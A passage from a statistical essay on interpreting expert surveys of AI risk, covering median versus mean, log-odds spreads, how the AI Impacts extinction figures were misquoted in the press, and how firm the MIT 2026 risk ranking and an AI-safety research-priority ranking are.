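| Answers (%) | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1, 5, 20, 30, 30, 60 |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 5% | 16% |
| Gave at least 5% | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Gave at least 10% | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Lower and upper quartiles | 4% and 6% | 0.1% and 30% |
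| Gap between quartiles in log-odds | 0.4 | 6.1 |

The median is the middle answer, so if X is the median, at least half of any panel gave X or more and at least half gave X or less. Both statements are true however divided the respondents are, although "half gave at most X" sounds much more reassuring than "half gave at least X".

The mean is the probability you would get on average by adopting a randomly chosen forecaster's answer. A few high answers can dominate it. In the split panel, four people's answers make up 96% of the total. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, compared the mean with the median on questions with known outcomes, using the Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better). For superforecasters, the median scored 0.111 and the mean 0.112. For the general public, the median scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159. This favours the median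 for ordinary forecasts, but nobody can score forecasts of extinction this way.

A threshold share depends on the threshold. At 5%, the tight panel looks more worried, and at 10% the split panel does.

None of these shows the spread as directly as the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. For small probabilities, the gap between them is best measured in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

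Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% are 0.9 percentage points apart, as are forecasts of 50% and 50.9%, but in the first pair one forecaster thinks the event ten times as likely as the other does. In log-odds, the first pair is 2.3 apart and the second 0.04. In the tight panel, the odds at the upper quartile are 1.5 times the odds at the lower quartile. In the split panel, they are more than 400 times as high. The choice of scale also affects how much a panel seems to converge. The gap between the sceptics and the concerned group in the previous section shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds.

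An answer of 0% has no finite log-odds. Analysts often replace zeros with a small number, but choosing 0.001% instead of 0.1% lowers those answers by 4.6 on the log-odds scale. It is safer to report the share who answered 0% separately.

### Doubt within forecasters and disagreement between them

For a yes-or-no event, a short formula separates each forecaster's own doubt from the disagreement between forecasters. If pᵢ is each forecaster's probability and p̄ is the panel's mean, then

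p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is the total uncertainty in the averaged forecast. The first term on the right is the doubt within forecasters, and the second is the disagreement between them. Disagreement makes up less than 1% of the total in the tight panel and 28% in the split one. (It is below half even there because most of the forecasters are themselves unsure.)

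In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. Across all the questions they put to a large panel of AI experts, each accounted for roughly half of the variation. Discussion can reduce only the half that comes from disagreement, unless it also brings in new evidence.

### How "half of AI researchers" spread

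The claim about extinction comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The organisers contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. Most questions were shown to only a random part of the sample, so each of the three questions about extreme outcomes received far fewer than 738 answers.

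| Question in 2022 | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Will advanced AI's long-run effect be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 559 | 5% |
| Will AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 149 | 5% |
| Will human inability to control AI cause the same? | 162 | 10% |

The claim is based on the last row, where 81 of the 162 respondents gave at least 10%. On the first question, 48% gave at least 10%, but a quarter gave 0%.

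The third question describes one way in which the second could come true, so it should have the lower probability, yet its median was twice as high. AI Impacts suggested that this could be noise, since different people answered each question, or the tendency to find a more specific story more believable. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also noted that the median lay close to the divide between two popular answers, 5% and 10%. Noise was a reasonable guess with so few respondents, as the means were 15.7% and 20.5%, a gap of 1.8 standard errors. But when AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2023 with several times as many respondents, the gap in means was 2.7 standard errors in the same direction, so the third question's wording probably does raise the answers.

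The claim began to spread widely on 24 March 2023. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, gave as its first takeaway that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that humans "go extinct from their inability to control AI". The talk refers to the right survey question but leaves out disempowerment, and it attributes to half of all AI researchers an answer given by 81 respondents. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), a New York Times essay published the same day, kept disempowerment but attributed the result to "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". Roughly that number answered any part of the survey, and the organisers had selected them for publishing papers, not for working at leading companies. The essay also left out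 the part about control, which makes the question sound like the one with a median of 5%.

A month later, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) wrote of "half of AI researchers" and then of "half of all AI researchers", and the only outcome he named was extinction. In May, the Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) described the respondents as researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to".

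The presenter Lester Holt described the result more accurately in a television interview. According to the transcript in *Video Link*, a forum post, he said that "nearly half" of researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. That matches the 48% from the question that 559 people answered. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* also reports 48% and describes the outcome correctly, but gives the number of respondents as 738 instead of 559.

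Harris and Raskin made the claim memorable by asking whether you would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, objected that nobody yet had a blueprint for this aeroplane. The comparison also leaves out what the other half of the engineers think. Passengers would not board if every engineer put the risk at 10%, but they might want to hear more if a quarter of the engineers said there was no risk.

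### The critics and Katja Grace's replies

Sundin put the response rate for the question at 4% (162 out of 4,271). Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to this kind of criticism in the AI Impacts methodology FAQ, explaining that most people did not answer a given question because the organisers assigned questions at random and had not shown it to them. Grace is right that random assignment adds no bias, but it leaves a wide 95% interval for 81 out of 162, from 42% to 58%. The 17% response rate for the whole survey is the relevant one for self-selection, and it is still low enough to allow plenty of self-selection. Sundin is also right that people with papers at two conferences do not represent all AI researchers.

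Another worry is that people who thought the questions alarmist gave up partway. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Grace calculated a worst case in which the least concerned 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the later extinction question. The true medians would then be at what are now the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, and the answer at both is still 5%. The median stays the same partly because so many people answer exactly 5%. The share of people above a threshold is more sensitive to dropout. In the same worst case, a share of 51% giving at least 10% would fall to about 46%.

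Some people may also have decided not to take part. Grace's best evidence on this is the check described earlier, in which respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. That makes it very unlikely that committed worriers produced the median. It is weaker evidence about the 10% threshold, since two groups can share a median and differ above it, and it doesn't account for sceptics who didn't respond. The self-selection formula given earlier can be used to estimate the possible effect. If researchers who would give at least 10% were one and a half times as likely to respond as the others, an observed share of 51% would mean a true share of 41%. If they were twice as likely, the true share would be 35%. The median would drop, but a large minority would still give at least 10%.

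Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who did not respond to the invitation, told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract more junior people. She was right, but this seems to have made little difference to the results. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that invitees with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. Of the highly cited researchers who took part, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Time in the field mattered more, as 48% of those who had worked in it for 20 years or more gave at least a 5% chance. Mitchell also objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, which does limit whom the results describe.

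The objections to the questions themselves are harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, told Scientific American that the questions asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. AI Impacts used several wordings, partly to see whether such details matter, and the medians stayed between 5% and 10%, but the wordings were all quite similar. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

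Grace doubts that this applies to AI researchers, because someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and because those who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Both are good reasons to doubt that a 5% answer usually means almost nothing. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random part of its next sample the "1 in X" format. Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction and that some evidence suggests the fraction is low, but most retellings get this wrong.

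*Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, a Techdirt article by the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, argues that AI Impacts' interests compromise its survey. AI Impacts has received money from several funders concerned about existential risk, and its fiscal sponsor was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the same risk. Grace replies that such surveys have been easy to fund, so AI Impacts has little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

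Readers can check the figures without relying on either side's claims about motives, because AI Impacts published its questionnaire and anonymised data. Weiss-Blatt's analysis used those data. The critics' count of 81 out of 162 confirms the published result, but they dispute its meaning. An organisation's interests can still affect which questions it asks and which results it puts first, and open data does not correct for that.

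### The 2023 survey and the missing 2024 results

In October 2023, AI Impacts widened the survey from two publication venues to six and offered each respondent $50. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. As mentioned earlier, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. (In one place, Grace and colleagues describe the top of that range as the share giving "greater than" 10%. That can't be right, because the median for that question was exactly 10%.)

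The published results include the distance between the quartiles for the three extinction questions. Since people mostly answer in round numbers, we can infer the quartiles themselves with some confidence.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Likely quartiles | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 1% and 20% | 19 | 3.2 |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 1% and 30% | 29 | 3.7 |
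| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 0.1% and 20% | 19.9 | 5.5 |

On the first question, the odds at the upper quartile are about 25 times those at the lower quartile. A quarter of the respondents answered above that range and a quarter below it, so these researchers did not agree on 5%. By the formula above, disagreement between respondents accounts for 39% of the total uncertainty, and each respondent's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. The much larger log-odds gap in the last row may come from a few people, because a small change in how many answered below 1% can move the lower quartile from 1% to 0.1%.

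The choice of threshold can change the headline drawn from the broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes. Since 58% gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, "most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk" and "most AI researchers put the risk below 10%" are both true of the respondents. The median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The drop in the share is more than four standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it, although answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts repeated hardly changed.

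In Grace and colleagues' graph, the confidence interval for when AI will outperform humans at every task was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They warn in the caption that it narrowed because the sample was larger, not because predictions converged.

The press misreported the 5% median in different ways. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presents the median of a wide range of forecasts as a joint statement. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Albergotti (2025) originally reported that 5% of AI researchers believe the technology will lead to extinction, which confuses a probability with a share of people. Semafor, which published the article, later corrected the error.

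AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, Grace described the results as "coming soon", but they appear not to have been published by early December 2026. The 2023 figures are therefore the latest published in the series, and they date from when GPT-4 had been out for less than a year.

### Panels that follow the spread

Karger and colleagues reported results from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament separately for each group instead of merging them into one median. The tournament included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median forecast was 3% among specialists in AI risk and 0.38% among superforecasters. The difference is less than three percentage points, but the specialists' odds are about eight times as high. A single median would have depended mainly on how many people the organisers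 had invited from each group.

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began publishing in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It also surveys superforecasters and the public, and is due to run for three years. AI Impacts recruits a new sample each time, so a shift between its surveys could come from a change in who answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers track how individuals change their minds, which may help separate real updating from noise.

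The panel's first results included forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% for 2040. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 30% to 81% for 2040 and from 10% to 50% for 2030. The range is wider for 2040 in percentage points (51 against 40), but almost the same for both years in log-odds (2.3 and 2.2). Both log-odds ranges are narrower than the 3.2 for AI Impacts' main extinction question, whose quartiles are only 19 percentage points apart.

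The Forecasting Research Institute wrongly reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to judge it rapid, would have answered 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance. Readers pointed out the error in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected both the post and the report.

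By September 2026, the panel had also forecast the probability of an AI-related catastrophe. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute gives the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and contrasts them with a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists other prominent estimates, including 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. These higher estimates don't necessarily contradict the panel's, because a panel with a median of 2% can include many people who would say 20%. The upper quartile or the 90th percentile would show whether it does. The panel's figures also don't show that experts have become less worried since the 5% median of 2023, because the event, the deadline and the people are all different.

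The panel's forecasts have also agreed closely when they were probably wrong. In a round that opened in April 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

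Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Errors that are mostly in the same direction are much stronger evidence against a panel than a single miss.

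## Checking how firm a ranking is: the 2026 MIT study worked through

Readers usually assume that first place in a ranking is clearly ahead of fifth. The ranking of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues is a good one for checking this, because they published intervals for the main results, the number of experts for each risk, and the underlying data.

The study ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The organisers emailed experts they had identified, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and recruited others through a public form and their own professional networks. They could count invitations only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. In total, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 finished all three rounds. Between rounds, participants saw histograms of the panel's answers and other experts' comments.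 The later questionnaires already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time, but an unchanged answer may only mean that someone didn't look at the question again.

### From 100 points to a severity score

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm by 2030, numbered from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that a person's severity score for a risk is the average level, weighted by the points. Someone who puts 40 points on minor (2), 40 on substantial (3) and 20 on severe (4) scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8. The severity ranking uses the mean of these scores.

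This calculation treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no larger than the step from negligible to minor. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm (up to 99 casualties) scores 3. So does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of more than a million deaths. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophes would do better to rank by the probability of catastrophe, which changes the order. False information is fifth by severity, but at least six risks had a higher mean probability of catastrophe. Two of them, AI misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%), aren't in the top five by severity.

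### Is first place different from fifth?

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity | Mean probability of catastrophe (95% interval) | Implied standard deviation | Share of resampled panels in which it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 27 points | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 20 points | 2% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 29 points | 40% |
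| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 29 points | 10% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 20 points | Under 1% |

(The last two columns are estimates from the published figures. The standard deviations come from the widths of the intervals and the number of experts who listed each risk as within their expertise. If the results include only people who finished all three rounds, there were about a fifth fewer experts and the standard deviations are about a tenth smaller.)

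The gap in severity between first and fifth place is 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. With 120 experts rating one risk and 71 the other, that gap would be significant only if the experts' severity scores had a standard deviation below 0.17. The standard deviation was almost certainly larger. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from severe to catastrophic raises an expert's score by 0.2, and the probabilities of catastrophe alone had standard deviations of 20 to 29 points. If the severity scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.2 to 0.3. The study therefore can't be used to determine which of the five risks is the most severe.

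The probabilities of catastrophe are further apart. Readers often compare such figures by checking whether the intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself, whose standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Dangerous capabilities is 4.9 points above competitive dynamics, with an interval from −1.9 to 11.7, so either could be the more likely cause of a catastrophe. It is 8.7 points above false information, with an interval from 2.1 to 15.3. That interval excludes zero, although the separate intervals for the two risks overlap. (These calculations treat the experts on each risk as different people, but some rated both. An analyst with the raw data should allow for that.)

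### Confidence intervals for ranks

The bootstrap used earlier for Kendall's W can also show how uncertain the order is. The analyst ranks the risks by their means in each resampled panel, and the places a risk takes in the middle 95% of panels form its rank interval. The last column of the table approximates this for the five risks, assuming that their means vary independently and follow bell curves. Dangerous capabilities comes first in 47% of the panels, while weapons and cyberattacks comes first in 40%, so the top two could almost as easily be in the reverse order.

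The simple bootstrap can overstate how certain a ranking is when items are nearly tied. Even if all the risks were equally likely to cause a catastrophe, chance would put some of them ahead in any one survey. The bootstrap draws its new panels from that survey, so it tends to repeat the accidental order.

The economists Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm published a method in 2024 that avoids this problem by starting from the differences between items. They calculate an interval for every pairwise difference, making the intervals wide enough that all of them hold at once with 95% confidence. An item's best possible rank is then one more than the number of items clearly above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of items minus the number clearly below it. The economists used this method to re-examine rankings of American neighbourhoods by social mobility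 and of countries by school results. The rankings of the best and worst countries held up fairly well, but several well-known findings about neighbourhoods did not.

We can apply a rough version to the five risks. There are ten pairs, and a simple correction for multiple comparisons (Bonferroni's) requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors. The largest gap, between dangerous capabilities and false information, is 2.6. Each of the five could therefore have any rank from first to fifth among them. For all 24 risks there are 276 pairs, and the required gap rises to 3.7 standard errors, or nearly 13 points for a typical pair. Dangerous capabilities would then be clearly above only the risks below about 9%, and probably couldn't be separated from most of the 18 risks with a mean of 10% or more. (The economists' own method is somewhat less strict than Bonferroni's correction.)

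When ranks are this uncertain, a survey report can group items into tiers. One rule is to put every item that isn't clearly below the leader in the top tier, then repeat the process with the remaining items. The boundaries can still mislead. Without the correction, dangerous capabilities is clearly above false information, but competitive dynamics can't be distinguished from either. Any boundary between dangerous capabilities and false information therefore also separates competitive dynamics from one of them, which the data don't support. Printing each item's rank interval next to its tier makes this visible.

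It also helps to check which results hold for more than one question. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization were in the top five both by severity and when experts picked the risks that most concerned them. Their place in the top five is better supported than any order among the three.

### Each risk had its own panel

Rank intervals account for sampling error but not for differences in who rated each risk. Experts chose which risks to rate, and the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues caution that experts may be especially worried about their own areas and that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

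Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity, and the two rankings differ in both the question and the respondents. The whole panel could pick it as a top concern, but only the 111 people who listed it as within their expertise could rate its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick risks outside their field because those risks are salient, or that the severity scale may miss some of what concerns them. The experts on overreliance may also be more lenient raters, and an analyst could check this with the public data.

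### What "18 of 24 risks" means

The study's best-known result is that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe by 2030, assuming no new safeguards. These figures are panel means, so they don't show that most experts gave at least 10%. For example, if 80% of experts said 3% and the other 20% said 50%, the mean would be 12.4%.

That example is fairly realistic. Its standard deviation is 19 points, and the answers on false information had a standard deviation of about 20 points and a mean of 12.8%. But with that mean and standard deviation, anywhere from about 5% to 85% of the experts could have given false information a 10% chance or more. Anyone can find the actual share for each risk by counting those answers in the public data. A reader who wants to know what most experts think needs that count or the median.

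The count of 18 also depends on the 10% cutoff. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. The cutoff matters in their second scenario too, which assumes cost-effective safeguards. Five risks stay above 10% there, three with means of 12% and two with means of 11%. One of the five, environmental harm, has a mean of 12% based on only 34 experts. If their answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval around that mean would run from about 5% to 19%.

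The definition of catastrophe is also ambiguous. The scale sets a threshold of $100 billion in losses over five years but doesn't make clear whether a single event has to cause them. One expert who commented on discrimination by AI expected that it would be hard to keep the cost below $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. It is also unclear how much of the probability is due to AI. When co-author Peter Slattery summarised the study in a forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a reader asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. The question matters most for risks such as inequality, which exist with or without AI.

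Combining the probabilities doesn't work either, because the categories overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if every catastrophe counted under all 18 headings. The study didn't collect estimates of a combined probability, and the paper warns readers not to infer one.

Saeri and colleagues use the 10% figure to argue for action, since a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. This argument can hold even if the ranking is unreliable, but only if the probabilities are roughly right. To support the probabilities, they note that the panel's judgements were broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose check, because anything from 1% to 100% is within an order of magnitude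 of 10%.

### How the summaries changed the results

Some summaries mistook the mean probability for a share of people. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) adds in its headline that "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". About one in five is the average probability that such capabilities cause a catastrophe, as the article's description correctly implies. The project's website makes the same error. MIT's *Severity Rankings* describes its bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", but the experts spread points over all five levels instead of choosing one. Another page, MIT's *Actor Vulnerability vs Responsibility Butterfly*, states that longer bars "mean stronger expert agreement". In the paper, the same bars are median ratings, so a unanimous rating of 2 gets a shorter bar than a divided panel with a median of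 4.

The panel size can also mislead. MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* lists the top five by severity, but only 68 to 120 experts rated each of those risks, and nobody asked them about urgency. The whole panel could answer a question about top concerns, which comes closer to urgency. In those answers, disinformation and loss of consensus reality replace competitive dynamics and false information in the top five.

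In other cases, journalists and companies misread the numbers themselves. CFO Dive reported that rogue or weaponised AI poses "10% odds" of catastrophe, but 10% was the reference level. The means were about 17% for misalignment and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that five risks "stood out with higher probabilities", but the study's published top five is ranked by severity, and at least two risks outside it have higher probabilities than the fifth. In *What 272 AI Experts Think You Should Be Worried About*, the software company Airia called the results close to "a calibrated expert consensus". The study explicitly does not present the probabilities as calibrated, and it sets no consensus threshold for severity.

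The universities' own press releases were mixed. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) opens by calling AI a "severe threat" to three sectors, although the experts had rated how vulnerable the sectors are, on a scale with no level called "severe". MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) includes the warning against combining the probabilities. But one of its headings presents the panel's beliefs as fact, stating that catastrophic risks from AI "are far above standard tolerability thresholds".

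### What the tests of safeguards show

Saeri and colleagues tested whether severity was lower in the scenario with cost-effective safeguards. For each risk, they compared each expert's two answers using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. All 24 p-values were below 0.001 after correction for multiple tests. The effect sizes (r) ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, which they describe as uniformly large.

If r is defined in the usual way, as the test statistic, measured in standard errors, divided by the square root of the number of experts, it mostly measures how consistently the experts' answers change in the same direction. If every expert's answer falls by a different amount, r is about 0.87, whether the average fall is 2 points or 0.01. Values of 0.73 to 0.84 therefore mean that nearly all the experts expected safeguards to help. This is unsurprising because the survey described the safeguards as pragmatic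 efforts to address the risks.

The tests don't show that the experts agreed about how severe the risks would be. Suppose that with safeguards, half of a panel lowers its answers from about 4.5 to 4.1 and the other half from about 2.0 to 1.6. Everyone's answers have fallen, so r is as high as it can be, but the two halves are still 2.5 points apart.

Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk. The mean probability of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities (to 12%) and competitive dynamics (to 7%), a proportional fall of about 45% for the first and nearly 60% for the second. Saeri and colleagues point out that higher starting values leave more room to fall, and that experts may have imagined different safeguards because the description was deliberately brief. The project's website ranks the risks by how much the safeguards reduce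 severity, but for these reasons the ranking is not a reliable guide to which risks are easiest to reduce.

### When the scale helps produce consensus

The experts also used 1-to-5 scales to rate how vulnerable seven types of actor, such as AI users and developers, are to each risk and how responsible each type is for addressing it. The study did set a consensus rule for these ratings, but the rule appears in three versions. All three require at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median. The methods section also requires more than 60% to be on the median itself, while a supplementary file sets that figure at 50%. The captions of several supplementary charts give only the 90% condition.

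To see how much the version matters, suppose that experts' underlying opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, and that each expert gives the nearest rating on the scale. The table compares a panel whose opinions centre on 3 with one centred on 5.

| | Centred on 3 | Centred on 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on the median | 52% | 76% |
| Answers within one point of the median | 97% | 98% |
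| 90% within one point (captions) | Consensus | Consensus |
| Also more than 50% on the median (supplement) | Consensus | Consensus |
| Also more than 60% on the median (methods) | No consensus | Consensus |

Opinions vary equally in the two panels, but only the panel with a median of 5, the end of the scale, passes all three versions. A median of 5 already requires about half of the answers to be 5, so the condition about the median adds little there. Answers around a median of 3 can spread in both directions.

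This helps explain why, in the study, 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median at the midpoint. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. They may be right, but the rule would produce some of this difference even if experts agreed equally about everyone.

They also say that better evidence could reduce disagreement over the vulnerability ratings, which is largely about facts. More data may not change disagreement over the responsibility ratings, because it is largely about values, such as how much blame belongs to a company that only supplies computing power.

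### A top ten based on three to 16 ratings

Ranks are more uncertain when only a few people rate each item. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked areas of technical research on AI reliability and security to help funders decide what to support. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 assessed at least one area. (They give the response rate as 10.6%, but 53 of 515 is 10.3%.) Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them.

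The list had 105 areas, which received an average of about five assessments each. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about an area from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise score" is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating, with a maximum of 25.

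| Place | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deceiving and persuading people, and for related abilities | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
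| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The product is highest for areas that do well on both questions, which is sensible for a funder, but it doesn't estimate harm prevented per dollar. A 5 means someone strongly agrees that the benefit would be significant, not that it would be larger than the benefit of an area they gave a 4. The numbering is also arbitrary, but scoring the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 leaves the top ten in the same order.

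The small number of ratings makes much more difference. All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5. A fourth rating of 3 would have dropped the area to a tie for fourth place, and a fourth rating of 1 would have dropped it to a tie for 14th. A bootstrap wouldn't reveal this uncertainty, because every sample drawn from three 5s averages 5.

Detecting hidden capabilities received the most ratings of any area, but its rank is still uncertain. The 95% interval for its score, calculated from the published variances, runs from about 16.9 to 20.3, which includes the published scores of every area ranked second to 16th.

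One way to account for the number of ratings is shrinkage, which pulls each area's average towards the overall average, most strongly for areas with few ratings. For example, suppose we add four imaginary ratings to each area on each question, all equal to the average across areas (about 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability). Monitoring AI agents then ranks first, detecting hidden capabilities second, and the area that ranked first in the published results third. The choice of four is arbitrary, but a funder should have more confidence in an area that nine or 16 people rated highly than in one that three did.

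The published list of the 15 most promising areas also doesn't match the stated rule for inclusion. O'Brien and colleagues state that they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions. The areas ranked 11th and 12th averaged 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability, so they should have been left out. The areas ranked 16th and 19th meet the rule and should have been included.

O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, because each had two or fewer ratings on at least one question. The absence of these areas from the top ten therefore doesn't mean that experts consider them unimportant.

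Two of the broader conclusions are also weaker than they look. The first is that 52 of the 53 respondents identified at least one area as both important and tractable. Respondents each assessed about ten areas, within fields they had chosen themselves. If they had only a 30% chance of rating any given area at least 4 on both questions, 97% of people who assessed ten areas would rate at least one that highly. The second is that high ratings for research on interactions between AI agents suggest "growing concern". A single survey can't show growth, and only about seven people rated most of these areas.

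The contrast between the top and bottom of the ranking is more believable. Tests and monitoring of AI systems scored around 18 to 20, while several areas of deep-learning theory scored below 9. The theory areas had only three ratings each, but the raters had chosen those areas as matching their expertise, so bias towards their own field can't explain the low scores. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many, which is about as much as the data support.

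## Writing up the result

Several of the misreadings above began with a correct number quoted without its context. The 3.4% of researchers' answers that were about existential risk was reported as "only 3% worry", and a mean probability of 21.5% was reported as one in five scientists. Organisers can't control how others summarise a survey, but they can publish enough for readers to check the summaries.

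### The minimum report

1. Whom the organisers invited, how they found them, when the survey ran, and how many people started, finished and entered the analysis.
2. The exact wording of each question, with its answer options and the meaning of both ends of any scale.
3. The full distribution of answers to each item, with the number of people who answered it.
4. An agreement statistic with its 95% interval and the value that random answers would give.
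5. The consensus threshold, if there is one, and the date on which the organisers fixed it.
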